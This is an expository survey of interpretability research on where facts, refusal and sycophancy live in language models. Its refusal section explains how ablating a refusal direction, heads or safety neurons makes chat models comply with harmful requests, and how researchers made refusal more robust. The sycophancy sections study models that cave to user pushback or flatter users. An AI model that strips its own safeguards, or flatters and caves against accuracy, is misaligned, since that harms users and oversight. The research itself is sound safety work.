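In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts, one at a time. Afterwards, the false answer was more likely than the true one on essentially all of the original prompts and on 96% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, which the edits should not affect, the true answer was more likely 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. Editing through knowledge neurons made the false answer more likely in only 29% of cases, up from 22% before any edit.

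Causal tracing found the largest effects in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, and ROME's edits generalized best there too. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But they had averaged over many facts, and the two averages can peak in the same place even when the location traced for a particular fact doesn't predict where to edit it.

### Tracing did not predict where editing works

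Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this separately for each fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each through the model's MLP layers, restoring five neighboring layers at a time. For many facts, restoration had its largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing this model. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for every fact at each of nine layers, ranging from the model's first to its last. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

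If a fact's location mattered, editing should work better at layers where that fact had a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

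These percentages need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves very little for tracing to explain. The paper's score on rephrased prompts is a fairer test because it is less saturated. Layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variation in that score, so there was much more left for tracing to explain. But tracing alone explained 0.1%, and adding it to layer choice raised the total only to 30.3%.

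Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task, since tracing measures where the true fact shows up. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other goals, and three other editing methods besides ROME. The table gives the share of variation in rewrite scores explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and tracing together, for ROME and for ordinary fine-tuning restricted to five neighboring layers.

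| Goal of the edit | ROME: layer → with tracing | Fine-tuning: layer → with tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Produce the answer that the noised prompt gave | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Get the true answer from a noised prompt | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

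The largest gain was 3.2 points, in the last row, where the task copies causal tracing most closely and has little practical use. Tracing added almost nothing for erasing a fact, the task that matters for removal. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so a diffuse signal can't be the whole explanation. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters, and all the facts were short English completions.

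### Two readings of the result

Tracing restores activations, so it shows where information about the answer is present as the model runs, but the weights that put it there may be in other layers. If so, a better method of finding those weights might still predict where to edit.

The other reading is that an edit can override a fact from many places. Each layer adds to the same stream, so a strong enough addition at layer 5 can outweigh what layers 12 to 16 add later, or they can outweigh it. Hase and colleagues write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, even a perfect map of storage would not predict where an edit succeeds. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues still call the idea surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

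The two readings are compatible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. On either reading, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored, because the same edit would probably have worked elsewhere.

The second reading also suggests that an edit can stop a model from stating a fact without removing it. If an edit at one layer can outweigh a fact stored in others, the weights that store the fact can stay unchanged. Hase and colleagues counted an erasure as successful when the probability of the true answer fell, so their scores can't distinguish a deleted fact from an overridden one. Their result shows that location hardly matters for stopping the output, but it doesn't settle whether location matters for removing the information. Later work tests this second question by aiming unlearning at the lookup stage.

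### What the located neurons contain

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those", about as cleanly as the method finds neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but also "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

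A method that scores neurons by their effect on a prediction should work for any prediction, so the existence of grammar neurons is a weak objection by itself. The limited effect of editing the neurons is a bigger problem. Zeroing the grammar neurons changed which form the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Changing these neurons shifts probabilities, but the rest of the model usually still determines the answer.

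ROME changes the answer almost every time, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits are narrow. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already reported that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. A model may store "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" in different places, in which case ROME could have found one of them correctly. Either way, someone who deletes one entry has to find the others too.

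The high-scoring neurons also may not store facts at all. Across 20 factual prompts in *Darkness Visible* (2026), an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to a group of only 27 "routing" neurons, and the same ones recurred for unrelated facts. Knocking out such neurons improved factual recall by 8 percentage points, so they appear to hinder recall of the facts they supposedly store. The paper notes that some overlap is inevitable, because routing neurons have large effects on everything and the method selects for large effects.

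Memorized text allows a more direct test because researchers can choose which weights to store it in. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made models memorize sentences about things that became popular only after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained only the output vectors of a random 0.1% of MLP neurons, then used five methods to try to find those neurons, selecting 0.1% with each method. The strongest method overall, Hard Concrete, learns a near on/off switch for each neuron and turns off as many as it can while the model still reproduces the text. It found 46% to 56% of the right neurons, depending on the model. The scoring method behind knowledge neurons found 14% to 54%, and random guessing found 0.1%.

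These are good scores for finding a few neurons among many thousands, but ordinary training doesn't confine a passage to 0.1% of the neurons. For passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, Chang and colleagues could only switch off the neurons each method picked and see what the model forgot. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons (about 2,600) that Hard Concrete picked for a passage erased 57.7% of its tokens on average. The same neurons also mattered for other memorized passages, and none of the five methods could erase the target passage without affecting others.

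### How concentrated facts are in newer models

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject of a prompt, such as "Angela Merkel" in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each.

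They first found the layer by which the model has finished processing the name. They copied the name's activations at one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could change nothing, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Then they tried skipping layers before that point, giving each skipped layer activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer. The remaining layers form a path. In a second search, they allowed the path to end at any depth.

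| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the first path, counting the embedding as one step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

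A typical fact therefore needs about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and no single layer holds it. The layer skipping emphasized in the paper occurs mostly in Qwen. In Llama, two-thirds of first paths use every layer up to the one where they end.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that these results explain Hase and colleagues' finding. If the model has to transform a name several times before the attribute is available, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of those transformations, whether or not the fact is stored there. The second paths fit the idea that many layers can supply a fact, but it is unclear whether the model uses these paths in an ordinary run or they work only when researchers force activations through them. The search extended each path greedily, one step at a time, so it probably missed some paths.

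How sparse a fact is again depends on the unit. Facts are concentrated by position. When the researchers overwrote the name's activations just after a path ended, the model lost the right answer in more than 94% of cases, for both first and second paths. Facts are moderately sparse by layer, with one path taking up 15% to 20% of the model's layers. Hochman and colleagues tested only whole layers, so the number of neurons is unknown, and a fact might depend on only a few in each layer. Position is the narrowest of these units, but it is a place in the prompt, not in the weights. Someone could block a fact there while the model runs, but deleting it would require changing every layer that can supply it, and perhaps also the heads that hold their own copies. Self-repair, which also occurs on factual prompts, makes deletion harder.

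Facts may nevertheless be one of the easier cases. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a range of tasks and repeatedly recomputed which weight matrices each task depended on. The important attention matrices changed a great deal during training, while the important MLP matrices changed much less. Chen and colleagues argue that methods that locate a behavior and then train only the parts responsible look successful mainly because researchers have tried them on knowledge tasks, where MLPs dominate. If a behavior depends more on attention, the parts located before training may no longer be the important ones when training ends.

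## How concentrated refusal is

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Unlike a factual question, a harmful request has no single correct response to check for, so researchers measure refusal by searching responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or by having another model judge whether a response is harmful. Neither measure is fully reliable after ablation, because a badly damaged model can stop refusing without giving a usable answer.

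### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the instruction and the response. At each layer and position they computed

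r = (average stream on harmful instructions) − (average stream on harmless instructions)

and kept the vector that worked best on separate prompts. Projecting this direction out at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

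Removing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, science questions and school math changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because these topics are close to ones that models refuse to discuss.

The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so one direction is about 0.02% of them. Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. They mean "sufficient" in the weaker sense, since the rest of the model was still running when they added the direction. They describe their result as an existence proof and note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

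Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a different refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model can stop refusing while its residual stream still represents the request as harmful, so the loss of refusals is poor evidence that the model can no longer recognize harm.

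The refusal direction also captures features unrelated to safety. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) took refusal directions from text prompts and used them to make vision-language models refuse unsafe images. At most layers this raised refusals more for unsafe images than for safe ones, so the direction carries over to images. But safe images also had a large component along it, and at one layer of Gemma 3 4B the model refused 96.4% of safe queries. Subtracting the average activation for randomly colored images separated safe from unsafe images much better, because part of that component came from the input being an image at all.

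### Several directions

Finding one direction whose ablation stops refusal doesn't rule out others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for more in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Ablating a direction had to stop refusal without changing responses to harmless requests, and adding it had to cause refusal.

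"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here contains every sum of non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the cone, it contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Every tested model had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

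Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. If a later neuron copies the stream's first number into the second, deleting the first also empties the second, even though the two axes are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction perpendicular to r also reduced the stream's alignment with r in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter test, which two directions passed only if ablating either one barely changed the stream's alignment with the other at any layer. Several directions still passed, though ablating each new one stopped refusal less often than ablating the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating r alone. Combining average-difference directions from different layers brought no such gain.

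A threshold would explain why removing any one of several independent signals can stop refusal. For example, if a model refuses when its signals add up to at least 6, and three signals supply 3, 2 and 2, then removing any one brings the total below 6, even though none could cause refusal alone. Other arrangements are possible. Wollschläger and colleagues may also have missed other mechanisms, because they trained all their directions toward the same target responses, which they had generated with the average-difference direction.

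Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The sets included crime, hate speech, questions with missing information, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

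Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, but the style of refusal differed. The direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from humanizing requests produced reminders that the model isn't human. They conclude that all the directions act as the same control over how much the model refuses. However, at the strengths in their main results, the models refused nearly everything, so any differences in refusal rates between directions would be hard to detect.

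Ablation is more informative. On a pool of prompts from all categories, removing the direction for a single category stopped between 0% and 74% of refusals, depending on the category and model. The direction for ordinary harmful requests stopped at most 14%. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 87% in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. One direction can account for most refusals, but only if it is computed from a broad sample.

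### One direction can have many writers

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and neurons, so its component along a unit-length refusal direction r is the sum of their components along r. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons, and any of them can contribute. Suppose the total is 10. Two heads might contribute 5 each, or 100 heads might contribute 0.1 each. Projecting out r removes the full 10 in both cases, but ablating the two strongest heads removes 10 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

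Some components matter without writing along r, because they supply information to the components that do. The number of directions therefore doesn't determine the number of components. The same was true of copying in GPT-2 small, where two directions had about as much effect as 30 heads.

In a brief analysis of Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction normally attended to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. This identifies large contributors but doesn't establish how many heads the model needs in order to refuse.

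### Heads and neurons

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) proposes a circuit made up of detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons, and tests it in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Chu and colleagues started from 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" in place of "model". Detection heads are those whose attention shifts most toward the harmful word. Refusal heads and safety neurons are those that write most strongly along a refusal direction while the model generates its response. The main experiments used the top 3% of heads for each role and the top 1% of neurons, or about 31 heads per role and 4,600 neurons in Llama 3 8B.

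Zeroing the detection heads or the safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction. Ten random sets of the same size had little effect. The random sets were not matched by layer, though, and the detection heads are mostly in early and middle layers.

In a second, more specific experiment, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral versions of a prompt. In five models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' output, and putting the harmful output into the neutral run closed 39% to 71%. The detection heads clearly influence the refusal heads, but most of the signal remains without them, as one would expect if other components also detect harm. In Llama 3 the two figures were only 0.7% and 18%, so this model seems to rely mostly on another route.

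Zeroing 1% of the circuit's top-ranked components reduced the share of safe responses to adversarial prompts from 75% to 2% in Llama 3, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama 2. Chu and colleagues take the larger drop as evidence that the circuit is not redundant. But they report no comparison with random sets of components for this test, so it can't distinguish the loss of a safety circuit from general damage to the model.

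In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tracked important weights during fine-tuning) asked which neurons safety training changes. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B first to follow instructions and then to avoid harmful responses, and ranked each model's neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages. They then ran the instruction-tuned model and, at each token, replaced the activations of the top 20,000 neurons with those from the safety-trained model.

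| Model | Share of MLP neurons replaced | Share of the safety gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's average harm scores on its main test, and the gap is the difference in score between the two stages. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect.

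This is strong evidence that a few percent of neurons can transmit most of the effect of safety training, with two caveats. The training method could only rescale activity inside the MLPs, so it couldn't have changed the attention heads' weights. The researchers also picked the neurons that had changed most, so replacing the random neurons, which had changed less, was bound to disturb the model less. A fairer control would match the size of the disturbance, as Gong and colleagues did for name movers.

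About 15,000 of the safety neurons also ranked highly when Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead, so these neurons are not dedicated to safety. Copying their activations from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained model made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe. Deleting these neurons would probably damage both behaviors.

Some papers give much smaller figures. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites three studies as showing that safety mechanisms rely on less than 1% of a model's parameters, but a share of parameters isn't comparable with a share of neurons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses stricter controls. It tests each candidate neuron against 300 control neurons from similar layers, uses mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and then repeats the search to find backup neurons.

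### SAE features against a plain direction

Intervening on SAE features might control refusal more precisely than intervening on a whole direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at one layer. They ranked the features by how closely their vectors aligned with a refusal direction, ablated the top 400, 800 or 1,600, and compared this with steering against the direction itself. An intervention counts as more localized if it changes behavior more for the same amount of change to the residual stream.

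A refusal counted as lost only when the response was both harmful and coherent. The coherence requirement matters because strong ablations produced gibberish that a safety classifier often labeled unsafe. In a manual check of 30 such responses, none was meaningful.

When Luo and colleagues matched the methods by how many refusals each removed, the SAE method reduced general ability about as much at moderate strength and more at high strength. They then matched the methods by the size of the change to the stream. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of prompts that the model stopped refusing. A positive number means the SAE method removed more refusals.

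| Relative change to the stream | Direction steered at all layers | Direction steered at the SAE's layer only | Same layer, within the span of the SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

When both methods acted at the same layer, the direction did better than the SAE. The SAE looks more localized when compared with the usual form of steering, but that form acts at every layer, so its share of the change is spread over the whole model while the SAE's is concentrated in one layer. The direction still did better when limited to the part that the chosen features could express, although the difference of −0.6 is too small to distinguish from zero. A second classifier confirmed that the ranking reverses when both methods act at the same layer.

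The SAE also had a large advantage in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but for those models Luo and colleagues compared it only with steering at all layers. That comparison was misleading for the 9B model, so it is weak evidence that the SAE is better in the other two.

Experiments on features also found no small set that controls refusal. Ablating any one of the top features made the model give a harmful, coherent response to at most 4% of the prompts, and the average was below 0.2%. The sets that worked contained 2% to 10% of the dictionary. Ablating features can damage other abilities. Removing 1,600 random features barely affected refusal but lowered accuracy on school math from 70% to 38%.

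For strengthening refusal, the plain direction again worked better. Cutting harmful responses from 91% to 30% lowered school-math accuracy by about 3 points with the direction and 19 points with amplified SAE features.

### Making refusal less concentrated

When a behavior that developers want to keep is concentrated in a few components, losing them could disable it. One response is to strengthen those components. Chu and colleagues doubled the output weights of their detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplied those of the safety neurons by 1.5. Under attacks regenerated against the edited models, the average share of safe responses rose from 43% to about 70%, while scores on general benchmarks fell by about two points. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful, with Mistral's refusal rate on these rising from 32% to 48%.

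In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to spread refusal over more heads. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they first ranked the heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B by the size of their output along the refusal direction. Harmful responses became much more common as they masked more of the top heads, up to 200 of the 784 or 1,024 in each model.

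"A few heads" therefore overstates how concentrated refusal is, and some of the effect came from general damage to the model. With 150 heads masked, 36% of Qwen's responses were some version of "I don't understand the question." The ranking also ignores sign, so it can include heads that reduce refusal, and the main results include no random sets of heads for comparison.

To spread refusal, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions, using dropout on whole heads. At each training step, every head had a 50% chance of being switched off, and they doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. They also trained on harmless instructions, without dropout, to preserve the models' ordinary responses.

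Dropout should favor spreading refusal across heads, because training can make the refusal signal more reliable by using more of them. If head i contributes cᵢ to the signal, dropout multiplies cᵢ by 0 or 2 at random, so the total has a mean of Σcᵢ and a variance of Σcᵢ². A signal of 10 from one head has a standard deviation of 10 and vanishes half the time. The same signal spread equally over 100 heads has a standard deviation of 1.

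After this training, the rate of harmful responses rose much more slowly as the researchers masked heads. Before training, four kinds of adversarial prompt had drawn harmful responses 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, they did so at most 2% of the time in three of the models and 0.7% to 21% of the time in Qwen2. Most benchmark scores moved by less than two points, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

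The main results compare the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same data without dropout, so some of the added resistance may come from the extra safety training. The slower rise under masking is more direct evidence that refusal spread across more heads, but the curve would look the same if the ranking had become worse at finding the important heads.

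## How concentrated sycophancy is

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers test for it in three main ways. In a pushback test, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"), and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. In a stated-view test, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question, and the model fails if it repeats that answer. In a praise test, researchers look for unearned compliments. For the first two, most researchers use only questions that the model gets right without pressure, since otherwise they can't tell sycophancy from ignorance.

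### Whether agreement and praise are one behavior

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used the average-difference method behind the refusal direction to compute directions for three behaviors: repeating a user's false claim, repeating a true claim, and praising the user. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) but almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

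Steering also separated the three behaviors. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other two by at most about 1 point each. The behaviors separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 39 points and another behavior by 8.

The researchers created the praise in these experiments artificially, by inserting phrases such as "You are fantastic" into responses. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by some of the same researchers, finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. Such exaggeration is partly a false judgment, so it may overlap more with agreement than compliments to the person do. Still, a model that stops repeating users' errors may well keep flattering them.

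### Pinpoint tuning

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to locate sycophancy. It used path patching, which swaps one head's output between two versions of a conversation and measures the effect on the final logits. About 4% of heads had a notably large effect. With these switched off, the model apologized after 18% of challenges, down from 100%. Fine-tuning only the heads selected this way, which the paper calls pinpoint tuning, preserved general ability better than ordinary fine-tuning.

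The ablation is good evidence that these heads matter for apologizing. The tuning result is much weaker evidence about location, since training 64 random heads gave most of the same improvement. As with factual edits, training can change a behavior by modifying parts of the model that aren't responsible for it. The improvement also carried over poorly to stated-view tests.

### Ranking heads with probes

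An apology is also not the same as a changed answer, so Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, counted only correct answers that became wrong after pushback. They trained a linear probe on each attention head in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, here whether the response is sycophantic, from a component's activation h:

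probability = σ(w·h + b)

Training chooses w and b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers ranked the heads by probe accuracy and pushed the outputs of the top k away from sycophancy along w. They searched over k and the steering strength but don't state the final k in the text, so their findings support a claim about a subset of heads but not about how many heads it contains.

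The table gives the share of initially correct TruthfulQA answers that became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLPs, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

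Steering the heads worked best in both models, although a random push accounts for about a third of the improvement in Llama. First-answer accuracy changed by less than 3 points. With the same settings, flips on MMLU and on a set of school science questions fell by 1 to 8 points. After steering, Gemma sometimes still apologized but then repeated its correct answer, so counting apologies would have missed the improvement.

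Genadi and colleagues also compared the 32 Gemma heads with the highest probe accuracy with the 32 lowest. The top heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own concession ("My apologies"), while the bottom heads spread their attention over the whole dialogue. But the researchers measured attention from the concession onward, so what the top heads attended to may not be what caused the model to concede.

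### Why an accurate probe doesn't identify a cause

A probe's accuracy on a head doesn't show whether the head causes sycophancy. Suppose a head writes 1 along some direction when the user objects and 0 otherwise, but no later component reads that direction. A probe on this head would be perfectly accurate, but ablating the head would change nothing. Another head might add the same push toward agreement on every prompt. A probe on that head would do no better than chance, but ablating the head might stop the model from giving in.

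The MLPs in Gemma look like the first case. Probes on them reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering along the probe direction did slightly worse than steering along a random one. The probes may also score well simply because they detect an apology that the model has already made. In the paper's example pair, the two conversations are identical until the second answer, so a probe can separate them only by using that answer.

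Successful steering is better evidence, but it shows only that altering a head's output can change the behavior. Testing whether the head's normal output causes the behavior requires ablation or patching.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CAUSM*, compared ways of choosing heads by removing each method's top ten from Llama 2 7B Chat. On questions where the user voices an opinion, average accuracy rose from 40.2% to 44.7% with heads chosen by probes, 45.7% with path patching, and 47.2% with their own method, which learns weights for all heads together and penalizes changes in the loss when the user's stated preference changes. On the worst of the opinion phrasings, removing the probe-chosen heads raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 23.8%, while removing the jointly chosen ones raised it to 31.0%. *CAUSM* did not include a comparison with random heads, but the ranking suggests that probes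 are a weak way to find the heads that matter.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

The strongest evidence for a small set of heads comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave three models multiple-choice science questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only the questions where adding the opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one, so the sycophancy rate starts at 100%. Then they replaced the outputs of selected heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the run without the opinion.

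In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing 4 of 1,024 heads lowered the sycophancy rate to 13.5%. It took replacing 10 of 1,024 heads to reach 18.6% in Mistral 7B, and 20 of 672 to reach 13.1% in Gemma 2 9B. All of these heads come before the layers where the answer forms. In Llama, the opinion begins to affect the last token at around layer 12, and the answer becomes readable from layer 17.

The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. Pasting each head's output from one question into a run on an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer. This effect was about a fifth as large as for the later heads that retrieve answers.

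Chen, Ying and colleagues also ran a blunter test, zeroing single heads. This raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points in Llama, 18 in Gemma and 16 in Mistral, and lowered accuracy without pressure by at most 6 points.

These counts apply to stated views. Of the ten strongest early heads in Llama, eight stayed in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer in other words, when the questions had no answer options, and when the opinion came only in a second turn. When the user objected without proposing an answer, only four stayed. Several of the heads that replaced them carry the model's original answer and seem to suppress it. This may explain why pinpoint tuning, which started from pushback, did little to reduce sycophancy toward stated views. The separation isn't complete, since the ten heads that Li and colleagues chose on stated views also raised accuracy under pushback,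 from 29.6% to 53.9% on MMLU and from 26.2% to 28.0% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

### Retraining 3% of the "neurons"

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, looked for sycophancy in the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and retrained the parts they found:

1. They recorded SAE features at several layers while the model processed sycophantic and honest responses.
2. They trained a linear probe on these features to distinguish the two kinds of response.
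3. They used the SAE's decoder to translate the probe's weights into a score for each entry of the vector that enters the MLP.
4. They selected the top-scoring entries across all chosen layers until these made up 20% of the total score. This took 3.2% of the entries in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.
5. They froze all other weights and trained the model to respond honestly to prompts that invite sycophancy.

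The paper calls the selected units neurons, but they are entries of the MLP's input vector. The training changed the weights that read from those entries and write to the matching entries of the output. "MLP neuron" usually means a hidden unit between the input and output, so the 3% isn't comparable with the neuron counts for refusal.

Higher numbers in the table mean more sycophancy. The first three rows give the share of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic option.

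| Test | Gemma 2 2B, before → after | Gemma 2 9B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views on language research | 91.3% → 50.0% | 98.6% → 83.4% |
| Views on philosophy | 90.4% → 50.2% | 98.7% → 60.8% |
| Views on politics | 50.2% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 86.1% |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 → 2.68 | 4.25 → 1.80 |
| Accepting delusional claims | 2.90 → 3.30 | 3.00 → 3.43 |

The paper's text lists politics among the improvements, but its results for politics are clearly worse in both models. The scores of almost exactly 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model that could no longer compare the options would get the same score. The paper reports no test of general ability that could rule this out.

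The evidence that these particular entries matter is also thin. Selecting entries with a probe on ordinary activations worked better on several tests in the 9B model, and there was no comparison with a random selection of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the probe's better results. They also warn that training so few units can easily go too far and make the model forget other things, and that they may have missed information in earlier layers by focusing on later ones.

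For comparison, pinpoint tuning of 48 heads left the language-research score almost unchanged, at 89.8% in the 2B model and 98.7% in the 9B model.

### A compact representation with no dedicated head

Up to this point, the search has been for parts behind one form of agreement at a time. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether agreement has different internal forms depending on the motive. They had Gemma 2 9B play different characters in 948 situations with social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading figures. The system prompt described one of three sycophantic characters or a neutral one:

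- Passive affiliative: agrees out of warmth and a wish for harmony.
- Strategic ingratiation: agrees and flatters to win approval.
- Defensive conflict-avoidant: agrees because disagreement feels risky.

A language model that saw only the responses identified the character 57.8% of the time from five options, including an anti-sycophantic control. Linear probes on the residual stream separated the modes perfectly from layer 14, which is less surprising because the probed model had read a different system prompt in each case. Without any character prompt, probes still reached 96.7% on situations written to provoke each mode, but the researchers acknowledge that these probes could be detecting differences in the situations' wording.

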